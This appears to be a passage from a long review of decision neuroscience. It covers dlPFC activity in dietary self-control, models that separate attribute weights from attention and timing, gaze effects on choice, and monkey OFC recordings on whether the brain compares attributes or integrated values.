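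Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable offer a third explanation, in which activity in the posterior dlPFC reflects the accumulation of evidence and is higher when a choice is closer. Suppose someone who cares mostly about taste faces 100 easy choices, in which one food is far tastier, and 100 close ones, in which the other food's health advantage nearly makes up for its worse taste. The person picks the tastier food 95 times in the easy choices, taking 1 second each, and 60 times in the close ones, taking 1.6 seconds each. The 45 healthy choices take 1.53 seconds on average, because 40 of them are close, while the 155 unhealthy choices average 1.23 seconds. A region that is active for as long as evidence accumulates will therefore be more active during healthy choices, even though the person has not suppressed any impulse.

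If health has the larger weight, the pattern reverses and unhealthy choices are slower. The model therefore predicts that focusing on health should shrink or reverse the difference in dlPFC activity between healthy and unhealthy choices. If promoting healthy choices instead requires more dlPFC activity, the difference should grow.

Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable tested this in a region taken from a meta-analysis of studies on inhibitory control, so they did not pick voxels using the data they were testing. When taste and health conflicted and people chose naturally, activity was higher for healthy choices (P = 0.02). When people focused on health, this difference disappeared, with a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The change between conditions was significant (P = 0.01). The result was similar for choices about money in a separate analysis of 49 people. Generous choices came with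 more dlPFC activity when people chose naturally, but not when they focused on ethics or on their partner.

These effects were small, about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, and not every prediction succeeded. The difference between health focus and taste focus was not significant (P = 0.18), perhaps because people made few healthy choices while focusing on taste. When one food was better on both attributes, the model predicted clearly more activity for unhealthy choices than for healthy ones, but the measured activity hardly differed (P = 0.84). The researchers accept that the region may do something that only correlates with accumulation.

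The test also does not rule out a version of the first view. If focusing on health increased dlPFC activity on every trial, regardless of the choice, the increase would cancel out in a comparison of healthy and unhealthy choices. Detecting it would require comparing overall activity between instructions.

Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable limit their claim to the posterior area. They think that a more anterior part of the dlPFC, where Tusche and Hutcherson decoded attributes, may well help to change the weights. This division is plausible, and it would explain why studies of "the dlPFC" disagree. If the accumulation account is right, higher activity in the posterior area during a healthy choice suggests that taste still has the larger weight, not that the weight on health has increased.

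## Separating weight from attention and timing

The studies of self-control treat a fitted weight as a measure of how much an attribute matters to someone, but a small weight can have other causes. Suppose a regression gives a person a taste weight of 0.6 and a health weight of 0.15, which make the cake and the apple equally attractive. Each point of healthiness may be worth only 0.15 to this person. It could also be worth 0.2, but the person forgets about health in a quarter of choices, so its average influence is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Or the person may consider health every time, but only after taste has pushed the decision towards the cake.

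Someone who cares little about health might need persuading, someone who forgets it needs a reminder, and someone who thinks of it late could slow down. Telling these cases apart also matters for brain imaging, because a region could represent health at its full weight of 0.2 in a person whose choices suggest a weight of 0.15.

### How a delay shrinks a weight

In an evidence accumulation model, each attribute adds to a running tally for as long as the person considers it. Suppose a decision lasts T seconds, and taste counts throughout but health only after a delay of d seconds. Leaving out noise, and writing Δ for the difference between the two foods, the tally at the end is

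R = w_taste·Δtaste·T + w_health·Δhealth·(T − d)

Dividing by T gives the average rate at which the tally moved:

R/T = w_taste·Δtaste + w_health·(1 − d/T)·Δhealth

A model that assumes both attributes counted from the start will therefore find

apparent health weight = true health weight × (1 − d/T)

If health starts to influence a 1.2-second decision 0.3 seconds late, it keeps 75% of its weight, so a true weight of 0.2 appears as 0.15. Suppose taste has a weight of 0.6, and a cake is 1 point tastier than an apple but 4 points less healthy. At the true weights, the difference in value between the cake and the apple is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which favours the apple. With the delay, the difference is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the person picks each food about half the time.

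T includes only the time spent weighing the options. If seeing the foods and pressing a button take up 0.4 of the 1.2 seconds, T is 0.8 seconds and the same 0.3-second delay leaves 62.5% of the weight. The delay has a larger effect on faster decisions, leaving 50% of the weight when T is 0.6 seconds and 87.5% when T is 2.4 seconds. If the decision ends before the delay is over, health has no effect, however large its weight.

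The formula is approximate, because in real decisions T varies with noise and with the size of the taste difference, but it suggests a way to tell a delay from a small weight. A small weight reduces the influence of health on both fast and slow choices, whereas a delay removes that influence from the fastest choices and leaves most of it in the slowest. Occasional forgetting is harder to detect, because it mixes choices in which health has its full weight with choices in which it has none, and the data don't show which are which. An experimenter can test for forgetting by reminding people about health before some choices and not others.

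### Cues to consider health

Todd Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Antonio Rangel manipulated attention in a 2011 study of 33 people who were not dieting. In the scanner, participants said whether they wanted to eat each of 180 foods. Before every block of ten choices, they received a cue to consider the foods' healthiness, their taste, or whatever came to mind. The researchers stressed that participants should always choose what they preferred, whatever the cue, and carried out one randomly selected choice.

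Participants agreed to eat 50% of the foods when choosing naturally and 34% after a health cue. The health cue increased the weight of health (P < 0.001) and reduced the weight of taste (P < 0.005). The taste cue reduced the weight of health but did not significantly increase the weight of taste.

Activity in the vmPFC correlated with value about equally well under all three cues. In people whose health weight rose more after a health cue, the effect of health on vmPFC activity also rose more (slope 0.69, P < 0.005). A region that carries total value, computed with the current weights, would produce this pattern. However, the researchers measured the effect around the point where each person's value signal was strongest, and in the study of dieters a similar procedure could have produced such a slope from noise. The result also fits poorly with the later experiment by Tusche and Hutcherson,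 in which instructions to focus on health changed people's weights without detectably changing what could be decoded from the vmPFC.

Hare, Malmaud and Rangel also compared eight models of how the regions influence one another. In the best-supported model, two areas of the left lateral prefrontal cortex strengthened the link between the vmPFC and a part of the dlPFC whose activity tracked healthiness. This model had a probability of only 0.25 of being the best of the eight, against at most 0.19 for any other, so the comparison is weak evidence for a mechanism.

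Cues on packaging may have less uniform effects. In *From attributes to value*, an fMRI study of colour-coded food labels, a red label increased vmPFC activity while people stated how much they would pay, but green and yellow labels did not. Average activity also doesn't measure an attribute's weight, since it can increase without healthiness having more effect on the signal.

The 2011 regressions could not show whether the cue made health more important or just made people think of it sooner. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of when each attribute enters the decision.

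### Timing attributes with a computer mouse

Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness*, looked for this by tracking the path of a computer mouse. Twenty-eight students rated 160 foods for taste and health, read a short text on the importance of healthy eating, and then made 280 choices between pairs of foods. In 240 of these choices, they moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two pictures in the upper corners. The pictures appeared only once the mouse was moving, so that participants would decide while moving it.

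The researchers divided each movement into 101 equal time steps. At each step, they regressed the cursor's direction on the differences in taste and health. They defined an attribute's entry time as the first step from which its effect stayed significant until the end of the movement.

Across the group, taste began to have an effect at step 55 and health at step 67. When estimated for each participant, the gap averaged 9 steps (P = 0.032, one-tailed), which Sullivan and colleagues estimate is about 195 milliseconds. Health never had a significant effect for 32% of participants. A later mouse-tracking study, *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, reports a gap of 144 milliseconds, with taste beginning to have an effect at 899 milliseconds and health at 1,044 milliseconds.

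The gap was much wider among participants with less self-control. When one food was tastier and the other healthier, participants chose the healthier one 25% of the time on average, ranging from 2% to 78%. Taste entered at step 60 and health at step 67 in the half with more self-control, compared with steps 56 and 85 in the other half. If the decision runs from the entry of taste to the last step, the formula implies that health kept 1 − 7/41 = 83% of its weight in the first group and 1 − 29/45 = 36% in the second.

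These figures are probably too far apart, because an attribute with a small weight seems to take effect later than it does. Suppose both attributes start to affect the cursor at the same moment, but the effect of taste grows by 0.2 standard errors per step and that of health by 0.05. An effect becomes significant on a one-tailed test at 1.645 standard errors. Taste passes this threshold at the 9th step and health at the 33rd, so the method would give a gap of 24 steps even though both attributes started together.

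Sullivan and colleagues recognised this problem and devised a measure that depends less on weight. They measured when each attribute reached 10%, 20% and so on of its own final effect, then extrapolated back to 0%. The original timing gap explained 29% of the differences in self-control among people who showed an effect of health. It explained 39% when the analysis also included people who showed no such effect, with their entry time set just after the end of the trial. The corrected gap explained 13%, and the relationship was no longer quite significant (P = 0.059).

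When the researchers added people's final weights to the analysis, timing no longer predicted self-control. They interpret this as evidence that an early start gives an attribute more influence on the final choice, as the derivation predicts. But the same result would appear if the timing measure were partly a noisy measure of the weights. The study makes it plausible that health affects the choice after a delay, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much self-control depends on that delay.

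### Estimating start times from choices

Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, estimated weight and timing together, using only choices and response times. In their model, when taste comes first, the tally changes at each step of 8 milliseconds by

w_taste·Δtaste + [1 if the delay is over, otherwise 0]·w_health·Δhealth

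multiplied by the length of the step, plus noise. If health comes first, the bracket moves to taste. The model can separate a delay from a small weight because they have different effects on fast and slow choices. When the researchers simulated people with known weights and delays, the fitting procedure recovered both.

They applied the model to 272 people from four experiments, including the mouse-tracking and cue studies. It fitted better than a model with a single start time, although its error in predicting new choices was only slightly lower (0.163 compared with 0.170). Among the 28 mouse-tracking participants, the model's estimates of when health entered the decision had a correlation of 0.50 with the estimates from cursor movements. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.81.

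Health lagged behind taste in only 130 of the 272 people (48%), and the average gap was 1 millisecond, with a margin of roughly 50 milliseconds either way. However, 174 of the 272 came from an experiment that recruited people who were trying to eat healthily and who had signed a commitment to choose the healthier food. They considered health earlier, on average, than participants in the other experiments, which may explain the apparent conflict with Sullivan and colleagues. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how common a delay is in the wider population, but the result does show that an abstract attribute such as health does not have to arrive late.

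Start times were fairly stable without any intervention. Of 37 people who made food choices two weeks apart, 76% considered the same attribute first on both occasions, and 92% gave the same attribute the larger weight.

The model also helps to explain the 2011 cue experiment. Health cues increased the weight people gave to health and led them to consider it earlier. Compared with natural choice, 70% of participants changed which attribute had the larger weight with a cue, and 64% changed which one they considered first. Some changed only the weighting or only the order. The larger health weight in the original regressions therefore reflected both greater importance and earlier consideration, in proportions that varied from person to person.

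### Stimulating the dlPFC

If separate processes set weight and timing, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Maier and colleagues tested this in the 174 health-conscious participants by passing a weak electrical current through the scalp over the left dlPFC. They randomly assigned 57 people to cathodal stimulation, which they expected to inhibit the area, 58 to anodal stimulation, which has the opposite polarity, and 59 to sham stimulation, which stopped after five seconds. Everyone made food choices before and during stimulation, always between a tastier food and a healthier one.

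Cathodal stimulation reduced healthy choices by 5.7 percentage points. In the model, the weight of taste rose by 0.14 from its earlier level (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25), and this change was 0.21 greater than in the sham group (0.01 to 0.42). Neither the start times nor the weight of health changed detectably. Anodal stimulation had no detectable effect on any measure.

Because the researchers assigned the stimulation at random, this is better evidence that the left dlPFC influences weights than any correlation from a scanner. It is less conclusive about which weight changed, because taste and health always favoured opposite choices in this task, so a larger taste weight and a smaller health weight would have had similar effects. The claim that timing is separate depends on finding no change in start times, and the study could have missed a small one. The electrode also measured 5 by 7 centimetres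 and covered two areas that had been more active during successful self-control in earlier scans, so the result cannot show which part of the dlPFC is responsible.

### Attention as a discount

The delay model treats an attribute as either absent or fully present. Attention can also move back and forth during a decision, and an option may still count for something while a person looks elsewhere. Ian Krajbich and colleagues captured this in the attentional drift-diffusion model. It is an evidence accumulation model in which the value of the unattended option shrinks by a factor g between 0 and 1. While the person looks at the cake,

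R(t+1) = R(t) + θ·(V_cake − g·V_apple) + noise

and while the person looks at the apple,

R(t+1) = R(t) + θ·(g·V_cake − V_apple) + noise

θ sets the speed of the drift. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* points out that when g is 1, gaze has no effect and the model becomes the standard drift diffusion model.

With the original values of 1.0 for the cake and 0.8 for the apple, g = 0.5 and θ = 1, looking at the cake moves the tally towards it by 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 per step. Looking at the apple moves the tally by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 per step, towards the apple. If someone looks at each for half the time, the tally drifts towards the cake by an average of 0.15 per step. If they look at the apple 70% of the time, the average drift is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.03, slightly towards the apple, even though they value the cake more.

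The same discount can apply to attributes. Suppose a person with true weights of 0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health spends 80% of a decision thinking about taste, and an attribute counts half as much while the person is thinking about the other. The apparent weights are

taste: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54

health: 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12

Comparing the cake with the apple now gives 0.54 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.06, which puts the cake ahead, whereas under the true weights the apple is ahead by 0.2. If the person splits their attention equally, both weights shrink to 75% of their true size and the apple is ahead again. A regression on choices cannot separate these effects of attention from a real change in priorities.

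Eye tracking can measure attention to options because they occupy different places on the screen. It is much less informative about attention to attributes when the options are pictures of food, because someone looking at a photograph of a cake could be thinking about its taste or its sugar. Researchers can show attributes separately, for instance as taste and health scores in different positions, but people may then weigh them differently from how they would with a real cake in front of them.

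### Gaze, the vmPFC and the pre-SMA

An ordinary food choice is over too quickly for fMRI to track how the evidence builds up. Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, extended the process to as long as a minute. Participants chose between two lotteries without knowing what was in them. Each lottery contained three to six snacks with different chances of being drawn. Every four to eight seconds, participants saw one random draw from each lottery, and they could keep sampling until they were ready to choose. They took 6.4 draws on average. The researchers analysed 23 of the 28 participants and had usable eye-tracking data for 20.

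This design separates the value on the screen from the value accumulated so far. If the left snack is worth 3 points more than the right one on the first draw, 1 point less on the second and 4 points more on the third, then during the third draw the current difference is 4 and the difference accumulated from earlier draws is 2. Activity in regions that supply values to the decision should track the current difference, and activity in regions that add up the evidence should track the accumulated one.

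To account for gaze, the researchers multiplied the value of each snack by the share of time the person spent looking at it. With a 7-point snack on the left and a 3-point snack on the right, the difference in weighted value is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4 for someone who looks left 70% of the time, and 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0 for someone who looks left only 30% of the time.

Participants more often chose the lottery they had looked at longer, even when the analysis left out the final draw of each trial. The table gives the main imaging results for the vmPFC, the dlPFC and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region in the upper middle part of the frontal lobe that helps prepare movements. All the measures are absolute differences, so they reflect how strong the evidence was, regardless of which lottery it favored.

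| Measure | vmPFC | Pre-SMA | dlPFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current difference | Positive, not significant (P = 0.062) | No relationship | No relationship |
| Accumulated difference | Negative (P = 0.002) | Positive (P = 0.023) | Positive (P = 0.020) |
| Current difference, weighted by gaze | Not significant | None reported | Not significant |
| Accumulated difference, weighted by gaze | Positive (P = 0.002) | Positive (P = 0.033) | Not significant |

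The pre-SMA result is the most consistent. Activity there reflected accumulated value and, beyond that, gaze. The gaze effect appeared again in an analysis of where people had looked on earlier draws (P = 0.028) and in one that gave recent draws more weight (P = 0.006). This helps rule out the possibility that the pre-SMA just becomes more active the longer a decision lasts, because time passes at the same rate wherever a person looks. However, participants answered by pressing a button with either hand, and Shevlin and colleagues accept that another region might play this role if people responded with eye movements.

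Activity in the vmPFC rose with the gaze-weighted accumulated difference and fell with the unweighted one. The researchers had expected it to represent the current difference, amplified by gaze, but found no significant sign of either. The positive and negative effects peaked about 26 millimetres apart, so different parts of the vmPFC may be involved. However, both accumulated measures come from the same food values, and regression can give overlapping measures opposite signs even when there aren't two separate signals. Shevlin and colleagues suggest another reason for the negative effect. When the difference between two options is large, one of them is often worth very little, so neurons that represent individual values could make activity fall.

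The size of the gaze effect is also uncertain. The main analysis set g to 0, meaning that a snack had no value while the person looked away from it. When the researchers estimated g from people's choices, the average was 0.77, and at least one person's estimate was 1.25, which the model does not allow. With g at 0.77, the value differences for the two viewers of the 7-point and 3-point snacks would be 4.0 and 3.1, instead of 4 and 0. Activity in the pre-SMA tracked accumulated value when the researchers recalculated it with each person's own g (P < 0.001). But that analysis had no separate term for value calculated without gaze, and the two measures are nearly the same when g is 0.77, so the result adds little to the evidence that gaze matters.

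The study gives more reason for caution about inferring attribute weights from vmPFC activity than guidance on how to do it. It found traces of value and gaze there, but not the simple signal of current value that many imaging studies assume. Recordings from monkeys also suggest that value signals in this part of the brain depend on where the animal looks, since some OFC neurons change their activity with gaze.

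### Does gaze change value, or does value draw gaze?

People look longer at what they end up choosing, but this alone does not show that looking affects the choice. A person may look longer at the cake because they already prefer it, or because they have already chosen it and keep looking at it while reaching for the button. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) examines the second possibility. In either case, fitting the attentional model to the data would produce a discount even though attention had not affected the choice.

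In the lottery experiment, gaze still predicted choice when the final draw was excluded, so looking at an option after choosing it cannot be the whole explanation. But someone who began to favour the left lottery on the third draw might have looked left more on the fourth and fifth. Because participants could look where they liked, their choices and brain activity cannot rule this out.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher controls attention, for example by keeping one food on the screen longer than the other. If the researcher picks that food at random, the person's preference cannot have caused the difference in looking time. Shevlin and colleagues cite several experiments in which diverting attention towards an option changed choices. At least part of the link between gaze and choice is therefore probably due to gaze influencing choice, although value can also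 attract gaze.

Another way to separate these influences is to interfere with the brain. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* reports that a region involved in directing gaze also contributes to comparing values. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, the fitted discount differed among groups of people with and without frontal lobe damage (P = 0.04), mainly because of patients with damage to the dorsomedial frontal cortex, which contains the pre-SMA. However, the analysis was exploratory, and no two groups differed significantly after correction (smallest P = 0.07).

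Gaze can affect choice without multiplying value. In *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, looking at an item matters because its value is uncertain. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might favour the food they have looked at longer, without any change in its value or in the weight of its attributes. Looking might also add a fixed bonus to whatever is in view.

Varying the values can help to separate a multiplier from a fixed bonus. With g = 0.5, looking at one of two foods worth 2 points each moves the tally towards it by 2 − 1 = 1. If both are worth 4 points, the tally moves by 4 − 2 = 2. A fixed bonus would have the same effect in both cases. The contrast is sharper for foods that people dislike. If both are worth −2, the multiplier gives −2 + 1 = −1, so looking at a food should push the person away from it, whereas a bonus would still pull them towards it.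 *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* analyses a snack experiment that cannot test this, because it offered only foods rated zero or above. The lottery experiment also excluded disliked foods for nearly everyone.

The equivalent manipulation for attributes is to control when each one becomes available. A health cue does this imperfectly, since telling people to consider health may also suggest that they ought to value it. An experimenter could instead show the same health score 0.3 seconds after the taste score on some trials and at the same time on others, in random order. If the person's priorities stay the same and decisions last 1.2 seconds, the fitted health weight should fall by a quarter on the delayed trials. If time pressure cuts decisions to 0.6 seconds, it should fall by half.

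## Testing whether the brain adds first or compares attributes first

The brain could add up each food's attributes before comparing the foods, or it could compare the foods one attribute at a time. Knowing how much each attribute weighs and when it enters a decision is not enough to tell which method the brain uses. Only the first method requires a signal for a food's overall value, which is the signal researchers are trying to break down into attributes.

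### Why choices cannot settle the order

Let a1 and a2 be the cake's scores for taste and health, and b1 and b2 the apple's. Then

(w1·a1 + w2·a2) − (w1·b1 + w2·b2) = w1·(a1 − b1) + w2·(a2 − b2)

On the left, the brain computes two totals and compares them. On the right, it compares the foods on each attribute and adds the weighted differences. The two sides are equal for any weights, scores and number of attributes. In logistic regression, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the totals, so the two methods also predict equally consistent choices.

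Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, credit this rearrangement to Amos Tversky, who discussed it in 1969. They use logarithms to extend it to attributes that are multiplied together. The rearrangement fails when value cannot be split into separate terms for each attribute. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary with the same title, gives the example of a lottery ticket whose value is the probability of winning times the prize, minus the ticket's cost.

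Brain recordings can also be ambiguous. Piantadosi and Hayden describe a way to choose between two gambles without computing a value for either. The chooser finds the attribute on which the gambles differ most in relative terms and decides on that attribute alone. Suppose one gamble offers a 60% chance of 10 drops of juice and the other a 40% chance of 12. The probabilities differ by 40% of their average and the amounts by 18%, so the chooser takes the first gamble, which also has the higher expected value (6 drops against 4.8). In their simulation, the difference on the deciding attribute correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value, so a neuron that encoded only that attribute difference could easily be mistaken for one that encodes value.

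### A test based on errors

Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024), in *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, examined two monkeys' errors for evidence of which method they used. The methods have different intermediate steps, so making one step harder should cause errors only if the animal relies on it.

The monkeys chose between two servings of sugar water that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each option appeared as a pair of coloured bars, with sweetness on the left and probability on the right. Both attributes had five levels. A bar's colour showed whether taller meant better or worse. For example, a blue bar of height 4 stood for the second-highest sweetness, and a magenta bar of the same height stood for the second-lowest.

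Suppose option A is at level 4 on both attributes and option B is at level 2 on both. A is better whatever the weights, so choosing B is an error. The table gives the heights of the bars in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | A: sweetness, probability | B: sweetness, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Taller is better for all four bars | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Meaning of height differs within each option | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
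| Meaning of height differs within each attribute | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In the second arrangement, the monkey can compare sweetness by looking for the taller blue bar, but to add up an option's attributes, it must combine bars with opposite meanings. In the third, each option's two bars work the same way, but to compare sweetness, the monkey must compare a blue bar with a magenta one.

Accuracy was lowest in the third arrangement, and the differences among the three were significant for both animals (P < 0.001 for monkey D and P = 0.03 for monkey C). The second arrangement caused little or no loss of accuracy. Compared with trials on which all four bars worked the same way, monkey D's response times differed only in the third arrangement and monkey C's only in the second. The researchers consider these response-time differences very small and possibly spurious.

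The extra errors are good evidence that the monkeys compared like attributes at least some of the time. The lack of errors in the second arrangement is weaker evidence against adding, because a monkey that had learned what each colour and height was worth could easily add the two values, even if one bar was tall and the other short.

Colour might also have contributed to the result. Two sweetness bars that worked the same way were the same colour, but the two bars of a single option were always different colours. Like attributes could therefore sometimes be compared by picking the taller of two blue bars, while adding had no such visual shortcut. Perkins and colleagues doubt that visual grouping explains the errors, because an earlier study found no change in decision strategies when attributes were grouped by background colour or proximity.

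They also found that a weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted the choices better than a product did, although multiplying would have earned the monkeys more sugar. They interpret this as support for attribute-level processing, but adding first and comparing attributes first predict the same choices when value is a weighted sum, so the fit does not favour either.

### Where the monkeys looked

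Because the bars were separate, the researchers could track which attribute a monkey was looking at. Before choosing, both monkeys moved their eyes between bars for the same attribute, such as from one sweetness bar to the other, more often than between the two bars of one option. This difference was larger when the options were close in value.

Attribute-wise comparison predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. The two bars of an option were only 1 degree of visual angle apart, so a monkey may have been able to read the second without moving its eyes. Each monkey also preferred one kind of bar, sweetness for monkey D and probability for monkey C. If a monkey directs 80% of its looks at sweetness bars, regardless of where it looked before, a move to the other option will be between bars of the same kind 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The eye movements therefore add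 only modest support to the evidence from errors.

### What the neurons encoded

Aster Perkins and Erin Rich then recorded 322 OFC neurons in the same two monkeys (*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, 2025). At least two years after the first experiment, the monkeys still made more errors when the meaning of height differed within an attribute (P = 0.002 and P = 0.050), but not when it differed within an option (P = 0.86 and P = 0.99). The habit was evidently stable, though nobody has yet shown it in other animals with this task.

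The researchers used regression to relate each neuron's firing rate to the sweetness and probability of the chosen option and of the unchosen one. A neuron that carries the total value of the chosen option should respond to both of that option's attributes in the same direction. About 10% of neurons did this at any given time. Between 20% and 30% encoded a single attribute, usually of the chosen option. Almost none encoded both attributes of the unchosen option, although comparing totals would seem to require that information.

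The researchers set their statistical thresholds so that noise alone would produce each pattern about equally often. A neuron that adds both attributes could still, by chance, pass the threshold for only one. If that had happened often, the single-attribute neurons as a group should have shown some response to the other attribute, but they did not.

Early in a trial, up to 20% of the neurons were best described as encoding the better or worse of the two sweetness levels, or of the two probabilities, regardless of which option it belonged to. About half a second later, most encoding followed the chosen and unchosen options instead. This shift would make sense if the brain compares attributes before choosing. But a neuron that compares two sweetness levels should fire more as one rises and less as the other rises, and this analysis did not find this pattern.

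The opposition appeared when Perkins and Rich accounted for where the monkey was looking. For a monkey looking at option A's sweetness bar, the table shows how a neuron's activity should change as each attribute improves, depending on what the neuron encodes.

| Neuron encodes | A's sweetness | A's probability | B's sweetness | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's total | Rises | Rises | No effect | No effect |
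| A's total minus B's total | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| A's sweetness minus B's sweetness | Rises | No effect | Falls | No effect |

The results most closely matched the last row. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at a bar, activity tended to rise with the value of that attribute and fall with the value of the matching attribute in the other option. Across neurons, the two effects were negatively correlated, at −0.47 when the monkey looked at sweetness and −0.86 when it looked at probability. When the monkey's gaze moved to the matching bar, the two effects swapped signs. The researchers found no tendency for neurons to encode both attributes of the option in view.

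This account fit the activity of more than 80% of neurons in each monkey better than one in which each neuron always follows sweetness or always follows probability. The attribute reflected in the gaze-related part of a neuron's activity therefore changes as the eyes move.

Monkeys tend to look at better bars first, which might have created a false link between gaze and value. To check, the researchers simulated neurons that ignored gaze and paired them with the monkeys' real eye movements. Fewer than 1.5% of the simulated neurons appeared to encode the attribute in view.

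The gaze effect was modest, however, with no more than about 10% of neurons significantly encoding any one attribute relative to gaze at any moment. There was also a weaker opposition between the attribute in view and the non-matching attribute of the other option, which a comparison of totals would predict. Before this analysis, the researchers removed all activity that tracked the attributes of the chosen and unchosen options regardless of gaze, so a neuron that steadily carried the chosen option's total would have lost that signal.

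The study therefore provides good evidence for attribute-wise comparison in the OFC, but does not show that integrated values are absent. The 10% of neurons that encoded both attributes of the chosen option might encode such values. Perkins and Rich suggest that these neurons instead reflect the reward a monkey expects once it has decided, since this encoding appeared later in the trial and almost no neurons encoded both attributes of the unchosen option.

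### Comparison before evaluation

In *Compare first, evaluate later*, a short commentary on these recordings, Hayden (2025) argues that the brain compares attributes before it values whole options, the reverse of the standard order. A neuron that encodes the difference between two sweetness levels already reflects a comparison, even though no neuron has encoded the overall value of either option. Hayden speculates that bringing specific pieces of information together at one neuron at the right moment may be very difficult, and that the brain avoids the problem by using simpler rules. One rule is to take the option that is best on the most important attribute. Another is to discard every option below a threshold on one attribute, then move on to the next.

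If the brain compares attributes first, it still has to settle conflicts, such as when the cake is tastier but the apple is healthier. Hayden accepts that nobody has identified how it does this. If it used a weighted sum, it would have to calculate something like 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, which requires a common scale for taste and health just as computing totals does. A rule that uses only one attribute avoids this addition, but both attributes affected the monkeys' choices, so the rule would have to use different attributes on different trials. Perkins and Rich found signs of the comparisons but not of the step that combines them.

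Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the common currency by noting that in decision field theory and similar models, a person compares options one attribute at a time, but the results add up on a single scale of value. Sripada counts a scale for such differences as a common currency, while Hayden and Niv reserve the term for a number that each option has on its own. The disagreement is partly about a definition, but it still matters for breaking a value into its attributes, because a brain that adds only differences would have weights for taste and health but no total for the cake alone.

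### The wider case against value signals

Hayden and Niv's case does not depend on attribute-wise comparison. They also cite a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, in which OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like a preference than a value on a fixed scale. Some later studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence favours a code that depends on the alternatives.

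They also argue that neurons that appear to encode a reward's value could instead encode its identity. This is a real risk when an experiment has few rewards. Three rewards can be ranked in six ways, so if a neuron's responses had nothing to do with value, they would still match the order from best to worst, or its reverse, a third of the time by chance.

Identity alone cannot explain all the evidence. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories of the OFC, describes neurons that respond to an odour paired with a juice, but respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, even though the odour still signals the same juice. Identity alone also makes it hard to explain the neurons that followed monkeys' indifference curves for bundles of two juices, because they responded similarly to different bundles that the animal liked equally.

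Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If OFC activity represents value on a common scale, a new combination of two 0.05 ml juice offers should produce about the same pattern of activity as a single 0.10 ml offer. The combination has to be new so that the animal cannot have learned to treat it as a reward in its own right. They knew of no experiment that had run this test.

Their most general objection builds on the problem of circularity. A neuron whose activity matches an animal's choices perfectly might encode preference instead of value. If its activity departs from the choices, researchers need another way to tell which of the two is right. Shi and colleagues report that values estimated from neurons sometimes differ from those estimated from choices, and they attribute some choice biases to processes after the comparison. This result is useful if the neurons encode value, but it cannot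 show that they do.

Hayden and Niv suggest instead that the brain often learns directly what to do. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the actor uses the critic's errors to adjust its tendency to take each action. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but these tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

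Sripada replies that such a system still depends on value while it learns, because a single scale of reward determines which tendencies grow stronger. Sripada also argues that people use value to decide which simple rule to apply in a given situation. These are reasonable defences of a general role for value, but they don't show that people compute a total for each option when they choose. Sripada accepts that people who use a simple rule don't compute one.

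### Disturbing the comparison

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) tested the OFC's role by interfering with it. Two monkeys saw two juice offers in sequence, then chose one. On half of the trials with two real offers, the researchers passed a very weak current of 5 to 15 microamperes through the OFC, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. A monkey can value the first offer as soon as it appears but can't compare the two until it has seen the second.

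The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices in each session:

probability of choosing B = Φ(η·[ln(units of B / units of A) − ln ρ])

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ is the ratio at which the monkey is indifferent, and η is the steepness of the curve. Suppose ρ is 2. With η = 4, the monkey chooses 3 units of B over 1 unit of A 95% of the time. If η falls to 3, that share drops to 89%, but the monkey is still indifferent between 2 units of B and 1 of A.

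Stimulation during the second offer made the curve less steep without substantially changing the indifference point or the monkeys' bias towards the first or second offer. Stimulation during the first offer did not affect the steepness. The current also did not make the monkeys slower, or more likely to fail to complete a trial or to repeat their previous choice. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison and left the offer values intact.

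The researchers varied the current from trial to trial, so this is stronger evidence that the OFC contributes to comparison than a correlation would be. It is less certain that stimulation left the values unaffected, because the monkey also has to value the second offer while it is on the screen, and random noise in that value would flatten the curve without shifting it. If that happened, stimulation during the first offer should have had a similar effect, unless the signal recovered during the pause between offers.

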